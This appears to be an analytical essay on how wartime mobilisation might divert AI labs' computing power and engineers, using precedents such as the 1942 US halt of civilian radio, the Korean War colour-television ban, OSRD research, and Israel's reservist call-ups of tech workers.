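The Defense Production Act's priorities power excludes "contracts of employment". The Pentagon could use a rated order to make a lab supply a translation service, but not to stop a researcher from resigning. China's mobilisation law obliges men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 to perform defence service, with some exemptions, so an official there could send a researcher to a military laboratory.

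Even then, the official would have trouble judging what the researcher did there. An inspector can count 20,000 GPUs and check within an hour whether they are running at full speed. But if a research team produces nothing useful for three months, an inspector would struggle to tell whether the problem was too hard or the team didn't try. The lab's managers would also know far better than the government which of their people were good, so a company that resented an order could assign its weakest engineers to it, deliver on time and keep its best team on the next model.

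## The Second World War halt in civilian radio and television

In early 1942 the American government ended the production of home radios in about three months and turned the factories over to military equipment. Civilian television, the industry's most promising new product, largely stopped too. If a government treated AI labs the same way, frontier scaling could stop in about the same time.

### How radio production stopped

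The radio industry employed about 50,000 people in 1940 and sold sets worth some $177 million. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, the armed forces asked it for $2 billion worth of equipment, according to the trade newsletter Heinl Radio Business Letter (1942). That was more than eleven times the value of its 1940 sales.

Officials didn't close the factories at once, because they hadn't yet placed most of the military contracts. In early January they planned to limit civilian output to about 675,000 sets a month, which would keep the industry going until the contracts arrived. Later that month the new War Production Board issued Order L-44, which cut output by more than 40% for 90 days. The order allowed almost as many sets as the earlier plan, which had called for a 25% cut, because officials now measured the cut against a busier period. Large firms had to cut output by 45% and small ones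 by 35%. Few small firms had military orders, so they needed civilian work to keep their skilled staff.

Development of new civilian sets stopped early. The January plan asked manufacturers to freeze their designs and drop any new model for which they hadn't made the tools.

On 7 March the board announced that civilian production would end on 22 April. *End of Wartime Civilian Radio Production* (2017), citing a newspaper of the time, reports that about $1 billion of war orders were unfilled by then, half of them with companies that made home radios. The board expected 95% of the industry to be fully converted by 30 June, according to the Office of Government Reports' *A Week of the War*, a government news summary. The board also expected output of military communications equipment to pass $125 million a month by the end of the year. At that rate, two months' production would be worth about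 as much as all the home radios made in 1941.

Thirty of the 55 manufacturers met the April deadline, according to *Victory* (1942), the official weekly bulletin of the Office for Emergency Management. RCA and Philco, two of the largest, stopped civilian production in the plants that made more than 80% of their sets. Together, these 32 companies held $780 million in war contracts, or 87% of the industry's total. RCA had begun to convert in 1939, according to its magazine, *Radio Age*. Companies that needed more time got between one and six extra weeks, in which they could build about 410,000 sets, or roughly 11 days' output at the 1941 rate. Half of these sets were for export to friendly countries.

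Civilian production therefore ended first where military work was ready to replace it. The stop order also led set makers to cancel their orders for parts, so some 250 parts manufacturers began converting to military work almost immediately. The head of the board's radio section thought the March order had greatly sped up the whole conversion.

Americans could still listen to the radio because they owned about 60 million sets, stations stayed on the air, and manufacturers continued to make replacement parts. Before the war, owners had been scrapping about 5 million old sets a year, according to *End of Civilian Radio Production*, so repair shops became much more important.

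### American television on four hours a week

Commercial television in the United States was five months old when the country entered the war. Manufacturers had sold perhaps 7,000 to 10,000 sets, most of them around New York. In 1942 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reduced the minimum airtime a station needed to keep its licence from 15 hours a week to four.

The shorter week freed transmitter operators and engineers for war work. It also saved transmitting tubes, the large vacuum tubes that generate a station's signal. These wear out with use, and stations could hardly replace them because the armed forces needed them. A hypothetical tube that lasts 1,500 hours would wear out in about two years at 15 hours a week, but in about seven years at four.

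Television viewers had little to watch. NBC's New York station showed mostly films and air-raid warden courses, and another New York station broadcast only on Sundays. Heinl Radio Business Letter reported that three manufacturers had agreed to put receivers in 100 police stations so that civil defence classes could watch the courses. The audience didn't grow, because nobody made television sets in 1942 and shops sold very few from stock.

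Nearly everyone trained to design or operate television equipment went to the armed forces or to laboratories that worked for them. Their move is a closer parallel to the diversion of AI engineers than the conversion of radio factories is, because they had been developing a new technology.

### Britain's television engineers and radar

Britain shut down television completely on 1 September 1939, two days before it declared war. The BBC had run a regular service from Alexandra Palace in north London since November 1936, and about 20,000 homes had sets. Officials feared that German bombers could navigate by the transmitter's signal, and they wanted the engineers for radar.

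Radar sends out short pulses of radio waves and times their echoes. The echoes are weak and last only about a millionth of a second, so the receiver has to amplify them without blurring them. A television receiver does much the same, because the brightness of the picture can change millions of times a second as the signal traces it line by line. Researchers trying to fit radar into night fighters found that Pye, a manufacturer in Cambridge, already made a suitable amplifier for its television sets. It worked at 45 megahertz, the frequency of the BBC's picture signal, and used a valve, the EF50, that the Dutch company Philips had developed for television. The researchers built the amplifier into their radar receivers, and the "Pye strip" became a standard part of British airborne radar.

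EMI, the company that had designed the BBC's television system, moved many of its engineers to radar as well. One of the best, Alan Blumlein, died in June 1942 when a bomber crashed during a test of H2S, a radar that showed aircrews the ground below them. In early 1941 the air force used the television transmitter at Alexandra Palace to jam a radio system that guided German bombers to their targets.

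Television was useful to radar because the two needed almost the same circuits. Within months, Britain could use television parts already in production, and the engineers who understood them, for radar.

### Camera tubes and high-frequency circuits

Although the public television service shrank, the American armed forces paid for television research because they wanted to use it to guide weapons. A camera in the nose of a bomb or an unmanned aircraft would send pictures to an operator in another plane, who would steer the weapon by radio. Pre-war cameras were too heavy for this and needed very bright light.

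RCA solved much of the problem with a new camera tube, the image orthicon, which it developed largely under military contracts. Light from the scene knocks electrons out of a sensitive surface. An electric field drives these electrons into a thin sheet of glass, where each one knocks out several more and leaves a positive charge behind, so the glass becomes most strongly charged where the scene is brightest. A beam of electrons then scans the back of the glass line by line. Some of its electrons stay on the glass and cancel the charge, so the beam that returns is weaker where the scene was bright. The tube amplifies this returning beam to produce the picture signal.

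Television-guided weapons achieved little. The US Navy used television-guided drones against Japanese positions in the autumn of 1944, with mixed results, and then ended the programme. But the image orthicon was roughly 100 times as sensitive as the standard pre-war studio tube, so from 1946 broadcasters could use it to show a boxing match or an evening ball game without extra floodlights. It remained the main American studio camera tube for about 20 years.

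Radar research also helped television. Engineers learned to generate strong signals at frequencies above the pre-war television channels, which later made room for more stations. Manufacturers learned to mass-produce cathode-ray tubes, which were the screens in both radar and television sets. In November 1950 General Electric showed engineers a miniature version of the magnetron, a radar tube, that was adapted for television sets and would cost about $1. Radio News Bureau (1950), which published a weekly trade newsletter, described this as the first use of the wartime tube in home receivers.

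### How long did the war delay television?

American manufacturers built few television sets in the first year after the war, but output then rose extremely fast:

| Period | Television sets made in the United States |
|---|---|
| All years before the halt | perhaps 7,000–10,000 |
| 1946 | about 6,500 |
| 1947 | about 179,000 |
| 1948 | about 1 million |
| 1949 | about 3 million |
| 1950 | more than 7 million |

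One way to estimate the delay is to suppose that without the war, television sales in 1942 would have been like those of 1946. Americans would then have bought 7 million sets in 1946 instead of 1950, a delay of four years.

That is probably too high. Sets had been on sale in New York since 1939 but sold badly, because they were expensive and there was little to watch. The post-war boom also depended partly on the war, because it drew on the new camera tube, cheaper screens, thousands of technicians the armed forces had trained in radar, and the savings households had built up while there was little to buy. A delay of two or three years seems a reasonable guess for television as a consumer product. The war may not have delayed the underlying technology at all.

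The FCC also held television back in peacetime, for nearly as long as the war had. It stopped licensing new stations in September 1948 because existing ones were interfering with each other, and resumed in April 1952. In October 1951 the country had only 108 stations. Denver had none, and when a local company piped in the World Series that month, police estimated that 50,000 people came to watch it on 92 sets on the first day (Radio News Bureau, 1951).

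Britain lost more time, as the BBC didn't resume television until June 1946, after almost seven years. A year later, fewer homes had a television licence than had owned a set in 1939. By late 1950 Britain had roughly half a million licences, while Americans owned about 8 million sets. The longer shutdown explains only part of this gap, because Britain had a third as many people and had come out of the war much poorer. But Britain had led the world in public television before the war, and it never regained that lead.

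### The Korean War and the ban on colour sets

The Korean War began in June 1950, yet that was the best year television manufacturers had ever had. They built 5,777,610 sets in the first ten months. The government limited the industry's metal but let it keep selling to the public. In June 1951 Edwin Gibson, a senior defence production official, told manufacturers about cuts of 30% in steel, 40% in copper and 50% in aluminium for consumer durables. He pointed out that the government, unlike in the Second World War, had not asked them to end civilian production, because the country was preparing "for readiness and not for all-out war". Pinkerton (1951), in *Manpower Shortage*, also reported his warning that a lack of technically trained people might become as hard a problem as the lack of materials. Television output fell to about 5.4 million sets in 1951, partly because of weak sales.

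The government did stop one new product, the colour television set. In October 1950 the FCC had approved the broadcaster CBS's colour system. Existing sets couldn't show CBS's colour programmes even in black and white without an adapter, and most manufacturers opposed the system. RCA, CBS's main rival, was working on a system that would be compatible with existing sets. CBS still began colour broadcasts in 1951 and asked for enough material to build 250,000 colour sets the following year.

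On 19 October 1951 Charles Wilson, the director of defence mobilisation, asked CBS to suspend production of colour sets to save scarce materials. CBS agreed the same day and ended its regular colour broadcasts too. Wilson also proposed that the whole industry stop developing colour television so that its engineers could do military work.

The manufacturers met Wilson six days later and talked him out of it. They told him that colour took only 5–7% of their engineering effort, that some companies already spent 80–90% on defence, and that colour research helped their military projects. Wilson admitted he had been misinformed. Another official, Manly Fleischmann, said the government would still ban production because starting to mass-produce a new product used up engineers far faster than developing it did.

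Order M-90 made the ban official in November. According to Time, it covered all commercial colour sets as well as colour equipment for cinemas and department stores. Ellerbee writes in *October 19, 1951…The CBS Color System Comes To An End* that colour sets were the only finished product the defence authorities ever prohibited.

Many people in the industry thought CBS had wanted the ban. Its colour set cost $500, or nearly $700 with taxes, installation and a service contract, and one big Washington dealer hadn't sold any. CBS had built only about 500. The manufacturer Allen DuMont said the government should force CBS to make the sets, because "they would lose their shirts". CBS's president, Frank Stanton, insisted he had intended to sell 250,000. Much of this comes from Radio News Bureau, which had campaigned against CBS's system and may have been too ready to believe the worst. But Time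 also found the industry "more relieved than not".

The ban certainly benefited CBS's competitors, who continued their research while CBS was unable to build an audience. The government lifted the ban in early 1953, and that December the FCC approved a compatible system based largely on RCA's work. The ban probably delayed good colour television very little, and it may have kept the country from adopting a worse system.

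### How well does the comparison fit AI?

The same factories could make both civilian and military radios. According to Heinl Radio Business Letter, Zenith's president said in January 1942 that the switch was going smoothly because it required no serious change in process, training or machinery. A cluster built to train AI models needs even less alteration to run finished ones, at least for unclassified work. A government that wanted to treat AI as it had treated radio would therefore face few technical obstacles.

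But it would probably have much less reason to. Officials expected military radio demand of $125 million a month in 1942, or $1.5 billion a year, which was almost six times the value of the home radios made in 1941. By comparison, the earlier estimate for 100,000 people running AI agents was 77,000 GPUs, or 1.3% of what the five largest labs used at the end of 2025. Military demand for AI would have to be about 450 times that estimate to exceed the labs' use by the same ratio. Dollar values exaggerate the contrast somewhat, since a military radio cost more than a home set. Even so, a complete halt would make sense only if the armed forces needed vastly more computing than they have used so far.

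The 1942 order also stopped the sale of a consumer product, whereas frontier scaling is mainly research. A government that copied the order exactly would stop labs from selling chatbots to the public and give the freed GPUs to the army, but labs could continue training models if someone paid for it.

The television laboratories are a closer match for AI labs' research. They lost most of their civilian work, but military contracts kept their engineers on related problems and led to a much better camera. This was partly luck, because guided bombs and television studios both needed cameras that worked in poor light. An AI lab that spent a war training a model to understand one enemy army's radio slang might learn little about building a stronger general model.

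In 1951 officials stopped production of colour television sets but let the research continue, which is what advocates of protecting frontier AI would want. But colour research used hardly any copper and only a small share of the industry's engineers. AI labs couldn't argue that their research uses few GPUs, because research and training take up most of them, at least at Anthropic. An official who needed a lot of computing power quickly would be tempted to take it from that work.

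Wilson's change of mind still gives the labs some hope, because he had to rely on the companies for basic facts about their engineers, and officials would rely on AI labs in the same way. The colour ban also suggests being careful about what counts as diversion. A lab with a disappointing model, or more chips on order than it could pay for, might welcome a wartime request to stop. It could then present a commercial retreat as a sacrifice for the country, even though the war would have diverted little from frontier scaling.

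A lab can resume a paused training run much faster than a radio factory could return to civilian work, but the factory lost little by waiting, because a 1941 design still sold well in 1945. The American halt lasted about 40 months, and GPUs are usually used in frontier training for four years. After 40 months of military work, they would be near the end of that period, so the lab would also need new chips.

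How much a war interrupts AI development may depend most on the war's size. Defence took about 40% of American national output at the peak of the Second World War, when the public could buy no new radios. It took about 14% during the Korean War, when the public bought millions of television sets a year.

If a restriction like that of the Korean War had cut the chips OpenAI added in 2024 and 2025 by 40%, its computing power would still have grown almost 11-fold instead of 17-fold, a delay of about four months. A halt like that of 1942, with no new chips for 40 months, would have delayed the company by at least 40 months, even if the army had taken none of its existing GPUs.

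## Does wartime research slow or speed fundamental progress?

American television engineers had a much better camera by the end of the Second World War, although the public had gone more than three years without new sets. If AI research gained as much from military work, a war that diverted computing power and engineers from the labs might do less lasting harm than the labs would expect. The best evidence comes from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), because it put so many American scientists on war work and economists have traced its effects into the 1970s.

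### How OSRD chose its projects

OSRD paid universities and companies to do most of its research, which was a radical step in 1940, when the federal government funded hardly any outside research except in agriculture. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how a typical weapons project began. Civilian specialists, often after talking to officers who knew the problem from the field, drew up a plan with possible contractors, a cost and a duration. A committee voted on these plans every week, and Vannevar Bush, who ran the agency, made the final decision. The contractor usually started work weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. Contracts often lasted about six months, and OSRD renewed them if the work was going well.

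Researchers could choose their methods, because contracts specified only a problem and a deadline for a report, but they had much less freedom to choose the problem. Bush's first condition was that a project should help win the war, and he preferred the atomic bomb to advanced rockets because it was more likely to be ready in time. To save time, OSRD also favoured contractors that already had staff and equipment. MIT alone received 23% of OSRD's research money. Most of the work was applied research, testing and small production runs. James Conant, one of Bush's closest colleagues, thought the time for basic research was before a crisis.

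OSRD made exceptions when the possible benefit was very large, as with the physics of nuclear fission. MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which developed radar, also continued some fundamental research during the war.

Other projects were meant for the war but proved useful only after it. The malaria programme tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals, yet the army relied on atabrine, a prewar German drug. Chloroquine, which came out of the programme, arrived too late for the soldiers but transformed malaria treatment in peacetime. OSRD's chemists failed to find a practical way to synthesise penicillin, but their work helped others develop new penicillins in the 1950s. Some research with long-term value went ahead even under a strict rule favouring quick results, because nobody could predict exactly when a project would become useful.

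### OSRD's effect on later invention

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, used patents to study how OSRD's wartime research funding affected invention after the war. OSRD signed more than 2,500 contracts, which led to nearly 8,000 inventions and about 3,000 patents. Gross and Sampat used these records to identify the places and technologies OSRD had funded, then compared patenting in them, before and after the war, with patenting in places and technologies that had received less funding.

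The 2023 paper "America, Jump-Started" found that wartime funding from the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) helped create technology clusters across the country, including those around Boston and in Silicon Valley. These areas then produced more patents, more high-tech companies and more jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention as a whole also shifted permanently towards the technologies OSRD funded.

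The wartime patents can hardly explain such a lasting effect. OSRD's 3,000 patents equaled roughly 7% of the 42,000 or so that the United States granted in 1940 alone. Gross and Sampat think the clusters sustained themselves, which could happen if skilled people attracted companies and those companies attracted more skilled people. Cold War research money is another possible explanation, but *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports preliminary evidence that the effects were no stronger in areas that later produced more government-funded patents. Other Cold War spending could still have contributed, because the armed forces also bought large quantities of finished electronics.

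The study can't show whether the country made more progress than it would have in peacetime. When the physicist Lee DuBridge left the University of Rochester to run the Radiation Laboratory, Boston gained a scientist from Rochester. A comparison of the two cities would make OSRD's money look productive even if the move added nothing to American physics. By October 1941, OSRD research involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists, and nobody knows what they would have discovered otherwise. OSRD also chose strong universities and promising fields, some of which would probably have grown fast anyway.

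Gross and Sampat are cautious about using OSRD as a model. They think it best suits an acute crisis with many urgent problems, and note that the armed forces were a customer ready to use the results. The United States had a small research system in 1940, but now thousands of companies and nearly 300 universities can do such work. Central coordination can be harmful when managers are overstretched. Much of OSRD's history comes from people who helped run it and had their own views on science policy, so it may be too flattering.

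### Did factories become more productive?

Economists disagree more sharply about manufacturing. The economic historian Alexander Field argues that American factories became less productive during the war and that most of what their workers learned was useless afterwards. His measure is total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital can't explain. He calculates it as

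productivity growth = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth.

Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, found that between 1941 and 1948 manufacturing output grew by 1.98% a year, labour by 1.94% and privately owned capital by 3.90%. The formula then gives productivity growth of −0.55% a year. This leaves out the many factories the government had built. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, found that capital including those factories grew by 6.75% a year, which lowers productivity growth to −1.40%. The table adds estimates for shorter periods from Field (2023), *The Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Between 1941 and 1948*.

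| Period | Productivity growth in US manufacturing, % a year |
|---|---|
| 1929–1941 | +3.05 |
| 1941–1944 | −3.7 |
| 1941–1945 | −5.1 |
| 1941–1948 | −1.4 |

On these figures, productivity fell by about 18% during the war and had recovered roughly half of that loss by 1948, when it was still 9% below its 1941 level. If it had kept growing at its pre-war rate, it would have been about 24% above that level. The pre-war rate is a demanding benchmark, because Field (2026), in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, considers the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the century.

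Output per hour of work hardly changed between 1941 and 1948. The fall in total factor productivity therefore comes from the extra plant and machinery, much of which was specialised for weapons. A war would probably waste less AI equipment in this way, since GPUs used to analyse drone video can later be used to train models.

Field blames the wartime fall mainly on sudden changes in what factories made. Companies also hoarded scarce materials and stood idle when parts didn't arrive. Workers did learn to build ships and bombers much faster, but the country soon stopped building most of them. Transport equipment other than cars rose from 2.2% of manufacturing output in 1941 to 20.7% in 1944, then fell back to 2.7% by 1948. Before the United States entered the war, engineers had already designed every aircraft that played a large part in it, so the factories were mostly making more copies of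 existing designs.

Robert Gordon, another economist, takes the opposite view to Field. He calls war production an "economic miracle" and argues that companies kept their gains because people don't forget what they have learned.

Part of the difficulty is measuring wartime output. A B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the older B-24. If it was worth three B-24s, the price of heavy bombers, adjusted for capability, had stayed flat, but if it was worth only two, the price had risen. Government statisticians couldn't tell which was true, so they assumed that weapons prices were flat. Field's comparison of 1941 with 1948 mostly avoids this problem because factories were making mainly civilian goods in both years.

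There is also good evidence of progress inside individual factories. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) found that government orders for aircraft raised productivity on the production lines that received them, mostly in plants short of capacity. Those plants improved their methods, outsourced work and reduced absenteeism. This doesn't contradict Field, because each production line can get faster while the industry loses time closing old lines and opening new ones.

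Other historians have largely accepted Field's main result. Mitch (2025), in *Comments on Alexander Field*, is convinced by Field's challenge to the idea of an economic miracle. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, agrees that productivity fell but suggests that success in the war made engineers more confident and companies more willing to pay for research. He gives the example of his father, a rubber chemist, who filed 0.8 successful patent applications a year before the war, 0.5 during it and 1.8 from 1946 to 1960. None of the later patents seemed to use anything specific he learned in the war. His company had also grown, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from confidence.

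### The missing students

Vannevar Bush argued in *Science The Endless Frontier* (1945), his report to the president, that wartime research had relied on basic knowledge from before the war and that the country needed to rebuild its stock of that knowledge. He also thought applying wartime methods to peacetime research was risky.

According to Time, the report estimated that the war would keep 167,000 potential scientists and doctors from earning degrees. About 17,000 of those degrees would have been advanced ones. The magazine added that the United States was the only great power that had stopped training young scientists.

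Bush wanted the government to fund basic research, so he had a reason to emphasise the damage. The neglect of basic science began before the war, when American laboratories were spending nearly six times as much on applied research as on basic research. Some of the missing students also caught up. The GI Bill, passed in 1944, paid for about 2.2 million veterans to attend college. Others learned on the job at places like the Radiation Laboratory, which grew from about 20 people to nearly 4,000 and employed students and recent graduates alongside professors.

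A physicist who finishes a doctorate four years late has lost four years of research. Field (2022), in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War*, argues that the war temporarily shut down basic scientific research. That seems too strong, given the work on fission and radar, but most scientists who might have done basic research were clearly doing other work.

### How radar helped the transistor

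In 1939 William Shockley and Walter Brattain of Bell Telephone Laboratories tried to make an amplifier from a solid crystal, to replace the vacuum tube, which was bulky, ran hot and burned out. They used copper oxide, and it didn't work. Early the next year their colleague Russell Ohl shone a light on a piece of silicon and measured a surprisingly high voltage. Different impurities had collected in two parts of the crystal, and the boundary between them produced the voltage. Engineers call such a boundary a p–n junction, and most semiconductor devices now depend on it.

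The war then interrupted the search for a crystal amplifier. Shockley left to study anti-submarine tactics, and Brattain worked on detecting submarines by their magnetism. John Bardeen, who would later join them, spent the war at a naval laboratory.

Meanwhile, radar engineers needed better crystals. A microwave echo might oscillate 3 billion times a second, too fast for the vacuum tubes of the time to amplify well. The receiver therefore mixed the echo with a steady signal of almost the same frequency. This produced a much slower signal that carried the same information, and ordinary tubes could amplify that. The best mixer was a fine metal wire touching a piece of silicon, but early mixers were unreliable because the silicon was impure.

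The Radiation Laboratory coordinated work on the problem at several companies and universities. The chemical company DuPont produced very pure silicon. Researchers at Bell Laboratories and the University of Pennsylvania learned to control silicon's electrical behaviour by adding tiny amounts of other elements, and a group at Purdue University did similar work with germanium.

Bell Laboratories set up a group under Shockley in 1945 and hired Bardeen. In December 1947 Bardeen and Brattain made the first working transistor, using a type of germanium that Purdue had developed for radar.

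The Second World War may well have brought the transistor forward slightly, though it is hard to be sure. It took the inventors away from their work for several years, but in 1940 nobody could have given them a crystal pure enough to be reliable. Bell Laboratories was already interested in silicon and might have purified it anyway, though probably not as quickly as the many laboratories that worked on it together during the war.

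Other companies could soon build on the work. The Radiation Laboratory published its wartime results in 28 volumes, including one on crystal detectors. Bell Laboratories showed the transistor to the armed forces shortly before announcing it in 1948, and the military did not classify it. In 1952, Bell taught engineers from dozens of companies how to manufacture transistors.

### ENIAC, Colossus and secrecy

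Computing also gained from war work, although Bush had turned down Wiener's proposal for an electronic computer. The army wanted firing tables quickly, so ENIAC's engineers froze the design early to finish the machine. To give it a new problem, operators had to set switches and plug in cables, which could take days. The team had already thought of a better design, which kept instructions in the same memory as data, but left it for their next machine.

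Radar research helped engineers develop computer memory. J. Presper Eckert, ENIAC's chief engineer, had worked on mercury-filled tubes that delayed a radar signal by turning it into sound. He realised that a series of pulses could circulate through such a tube indefinitely and so store numbers.

These ideas spread quickly. The mathematician John von Neumann described the new design in a June 1945 report, and copies circulated widely. The University of Pennsylvania taught a course on computers in the summer of 1946. Maurice Wilkes, who attended, had a computer of this kind running in Cambridge, England, less than three years later.

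Tommy Flowers and his colleagues at the British Post Office built Colossus to help codebreakers break the cipher that protected German high-command teleprinter messages. The first machine started work in February 1944, almost two years before ENIAC's first calculations, and ten were running by the end of the war. Colossus was not a general-purpose computer, but it showed that a machine with well over a thousand vacuum tubes could run reliably, which many engineers had doubted. After the war, Britain dismantled most of the machines and kept them secret until the 1970s.

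Some of the knowledge survived in people's heads. Max Newman, who had run the section that used Colossus, founded a computing laboratory in Manchester, where in June 1948 a computer first ran a program stored in its own memory. But engineers who hadn't worked on Colossus had to rediscover what Flowers already knew.

In 1940 Congress let the American Patent Office withhold a patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. Gross and Sampat report that at the height of the war, such orders covered more than half of the patents in some sensitive fields and up to 90% in others. Gross found that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view but also made it harder for others to build on the inventions. Affected companies that didn't supply the government turned away from patenting in those fields.

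### Would AI research gain from war work?

War work helped later research most when both needed the same techniques. Radar engineers and the inventors of the transistor both needed pure crystals, but the ability to build a bomber every hour was no longer needed after the war. For AI, the overlap could be large. A military cyber unit would want agents that can work for many hours without losing track of their task, and an army short of GPUs would want models that need less computing power to produce the same answer. A lab could use both improvements to build its next model.

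Such improvements might make up for a small diversion. Suppose the army took the 77,000 GPUs in the earlier estimate from the roughly 780,000 that OpenAI may have used for experiments and related work in 2025. OpenAI would lose about 10% of that computing power, but it could run as many experiments as before if each used about 10% less computing. Wartime pressure to save computing could plausibly produce a saving of that size. But if the army took half of the GPUs, each experiment would have to use half as much computing, which the lab probably couldn't achieve through war work alone.

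AI differs most from the physics of the 1940s in how much its progress depends on computing power. Physicists who spent three years on radar learned about microwaves, and AI engineers might also return from military work with useful skills. But AI researchers learn much of what they know by running experiments, and some methods show their value only at a large scale. GPUs used to translate intercepted messages for three years would be unavailable for those experiments, and they would be older when they were returned to research. A large diversion of computing power would therefore probably slow frontier AI during the war, even if the engineers learned a lot.

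Extra money might reduce the loss. OSRD spent about $536 million, 10 to 100 times what the whole government had been investing in research. It paid for new laboratories and equipment, but it had to take most of its senior scientists from other work. Some wartime equipment later served basic science, such as the surplus army radar with which Bernard Lovell began his radio astronomy near Manchester in 1945.

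A government would find it harder to transform AI in the same way. OSRD's total spending was a little over $9 billion in 2022 prices, about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Extra government money also can't immediately produce more GPUs, so the Pentagon might buy chips that a lab would otherwise have bought. In a war of several years, government orders could pay for new chip factories and power plants, and researchers might inherit some of the military's GPUs afterwards, though many would by then be too old for frontier training.

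The open release of results is the least likely benefit. The United States published most of its radar research after 1945, when its enemies had surrendered, but kept the design of nuclear weapons secret. Leaders who thought frontier AI could decide a war would probably keep it secret too, especially if the war ended in a truce with a rival that still had its own labs. AI companies already keep many of their methods secret. Ideas spread partly because researchers change jobs, but wartime security rules could stop them from doing so.

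A government could still release some of what its researchers learned, such as ways to make models cheaper to run, without publishing the models, but this would take planning. OSRD paid members of the Radiation Laboratory to stay for months after Japan surrendered and write up their work, though most of them wanted to go home.

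## Who gets the engineers?

Most of OSRD's scientists took up war work because colleagues asked them to. In October 2023 Israel moved its engineers much faster, by calling up army reservists. De Vynck (2023), in *Israel’s vaunted tech sector is going to war*, estimated that Israel called up 360,000 people, almost 4% of its population. The same share of Americans would be more than 12 million people, roughly the size of the US armed forces at their 1945 peak.

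### How many technology workers Israel called up

Early estimates of the share of staff that technology companies lost were mostly too high. A consultant told De Vynck that most companies were losing 10–25% of their staff. Ynetnews gave 10–15% for most major companies, and Australian Jewish News' *70 per cent of tech firms face operating difficulties* gave 15–20% for the industry. CTech's *Survey* reported an average of about 10%.

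The best count, from the government's workforce survey, appears in the Israel Innovation Authority's *2024 Annual Report The State of High Tech* (2024). In the last quarter of 2023, 28,000 technology workers, or 7% of the total, were away on reserve duty, compared with several hundred in a normal quarter. In January and February 2024 the number fell below 12,000, about 3%. If these figures are averages, the industry lost a little over 2% of a year's working time in the first five months of the war.

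Research and development lost more than other departments. It accounted for 60% of the absent workers but 49% of jobs, and almost one in ten of its staff was away. This is probably partly because the army calls up mostly men. Women hold a third of the industry's jobs but made up less than 6% of its reservists. *Small startups hurt most by wartime challenges*, in The Times of Israel, reported that some start-ups lost their founders, chief executives, or heads of research or sales.

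Many reservists served more than once. The technology chief of a cybersecurity company told the Israel Innovation Authority in spring 2024 that employees had been coming and going for six months, and that the army called them up again as soon as they settled back in. The invasion of Lebanon that autumn brought more call-ups, and in August 2025 the army said it would call up 60,000 reservists for an offensive in Gaza City. There seems to be no count as good as the one for 2023 of the technology workers called up in these later rounds.

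### Delays, funding and relocation

The Israel Innovation Authority has surveyed companies several times since the war began. It ran the first survey, *Preliminary survey on the state of high-tech since the war broke out*, with the Start-Up Nation Policy Institute, a research group. Later surveys include *Hi-tech Companies’ Status Survey* (2025) and, during the war with Iran, *High-Tech Survey Amidst the War* (2026).

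| Survey | Companies | Delays and disruption | Funding | Relocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | about 500 | 70% disrupted by call-ups | Over 40% had an investment cancelled or delayed | Not reported |
| November 2024 | 664 | 32% named delays or missed deadlines as the war's main effect on their plans | 43% named it as their main challenge | One in five had moved activity or staff abroad |
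| March 2026 | 637 | 42% had significant development delays | 71% affected | 31% considering it |

The questions changed between surveys, so the figures don't show a trend. They may also exaggerate the damage, because companies chose whether to answer, and the authority warned in 2023 that those in trouble had more reason to. In November 2024 it invited 8,800 companies to take part, and fewer than 8% replied.

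Still, reserve duty caused some of the harm. In the November 2024 survey, 58% of companies where a large share of employees or their spouses had served reported a significant or extensive effect, compared with 17% of those where the share was small. Some key people had been away for six months, and some came back with symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Others needed time off before they could work properly again, so employers lost more working time than the months their staff spent in uniform.

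Many of the industry's other problems had little to do with absent staff. Start-ups raised 55% less money in 2023 than in 2022, a decline that began well before October. In the November 2024 survey, 74% of companies said cancelled flights made it hard to do business. Hiring got easier for some companies early in the war because more people were looking for work, although experienced engineers remained scarce.

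Companies had also begun to leave before the war. Start-Up Nation Central's *Ecosystem survey summary* (July 2023) found companies and investors moving activity abroad during the dispute over the government's plan to weaken the courts. A later survey by the same organisation found that 24% of companies had moved some operations out of Israel or expanded globally, according to Entrepreneur Loop's *The Impact of War on Israeli Startups*. That figure is hard to interpret because healthy companies may also expand abroad.

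The figures for individual workers are more useful. All Israel News reports that an average of 570 technology workers a month left Israel between January and September 2023, and 826 a month from the start of the war until July 2024. About 8,300 left in those ten months. At the earlier rate, 5,700 would have left, so the war may account for about 2,600 departures, or less than 1% of the workforce. But EU Reporter notes that the 8,300 left for a year or more, whereas most reservists returned to work within months.

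Israel's high-tech industry recovered in 2025, while the fighting continued for much of the year. Output grew by 8.2%, and companies raised 30% more money than in 2024. But growth over the three years from 2023 averaged 1.9% a year, compared with 6.5% between 2008 and 2022, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *The State of High Tech 2026* (2026). The authority puts the shortfall at 19 billion shekels, about 5% of output, though three years at those rates would leave a gap closer to 50 billion. It also estimates that a stronger shekel reduced output by 21 billion in 2025, because the industry earns mostly dollars. No one could reliably isolate the effect of reserve duty from these figures.

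Research and development jobs in Israeli high-tech fell by about 3,500 in 2025, the first decline in a decade. The Israel Innovation Authority's *Israeli High-Tech Annual Report Demonstrates Strength* (2026) attributes this partly to AI tools that speed up programming. Companies were also moving development to Eastern Europe and the United States. Ynetnews' *Israel’s high-tech R&D jobs fall for first time, raising brain drain fears* also cites repeated delays caused by reserve duty. A company that can't rely on its Israeli engineers being at work has a reason to hire elsewhere, so short absences might have a lasting effect even if all the reservists return.

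During the war with Iran in March 2026, 48% of companies reported that more than a quarter of their staff were absent. This is much worse than anything in the 2023 count, but the absentees included parents whose children's schools had closed and people who couldn't travel to work for security reasons, as well as reservists. Missile attacks can therefore keep many employees away from work without moving any engineers into the army.

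### AI work in uniform

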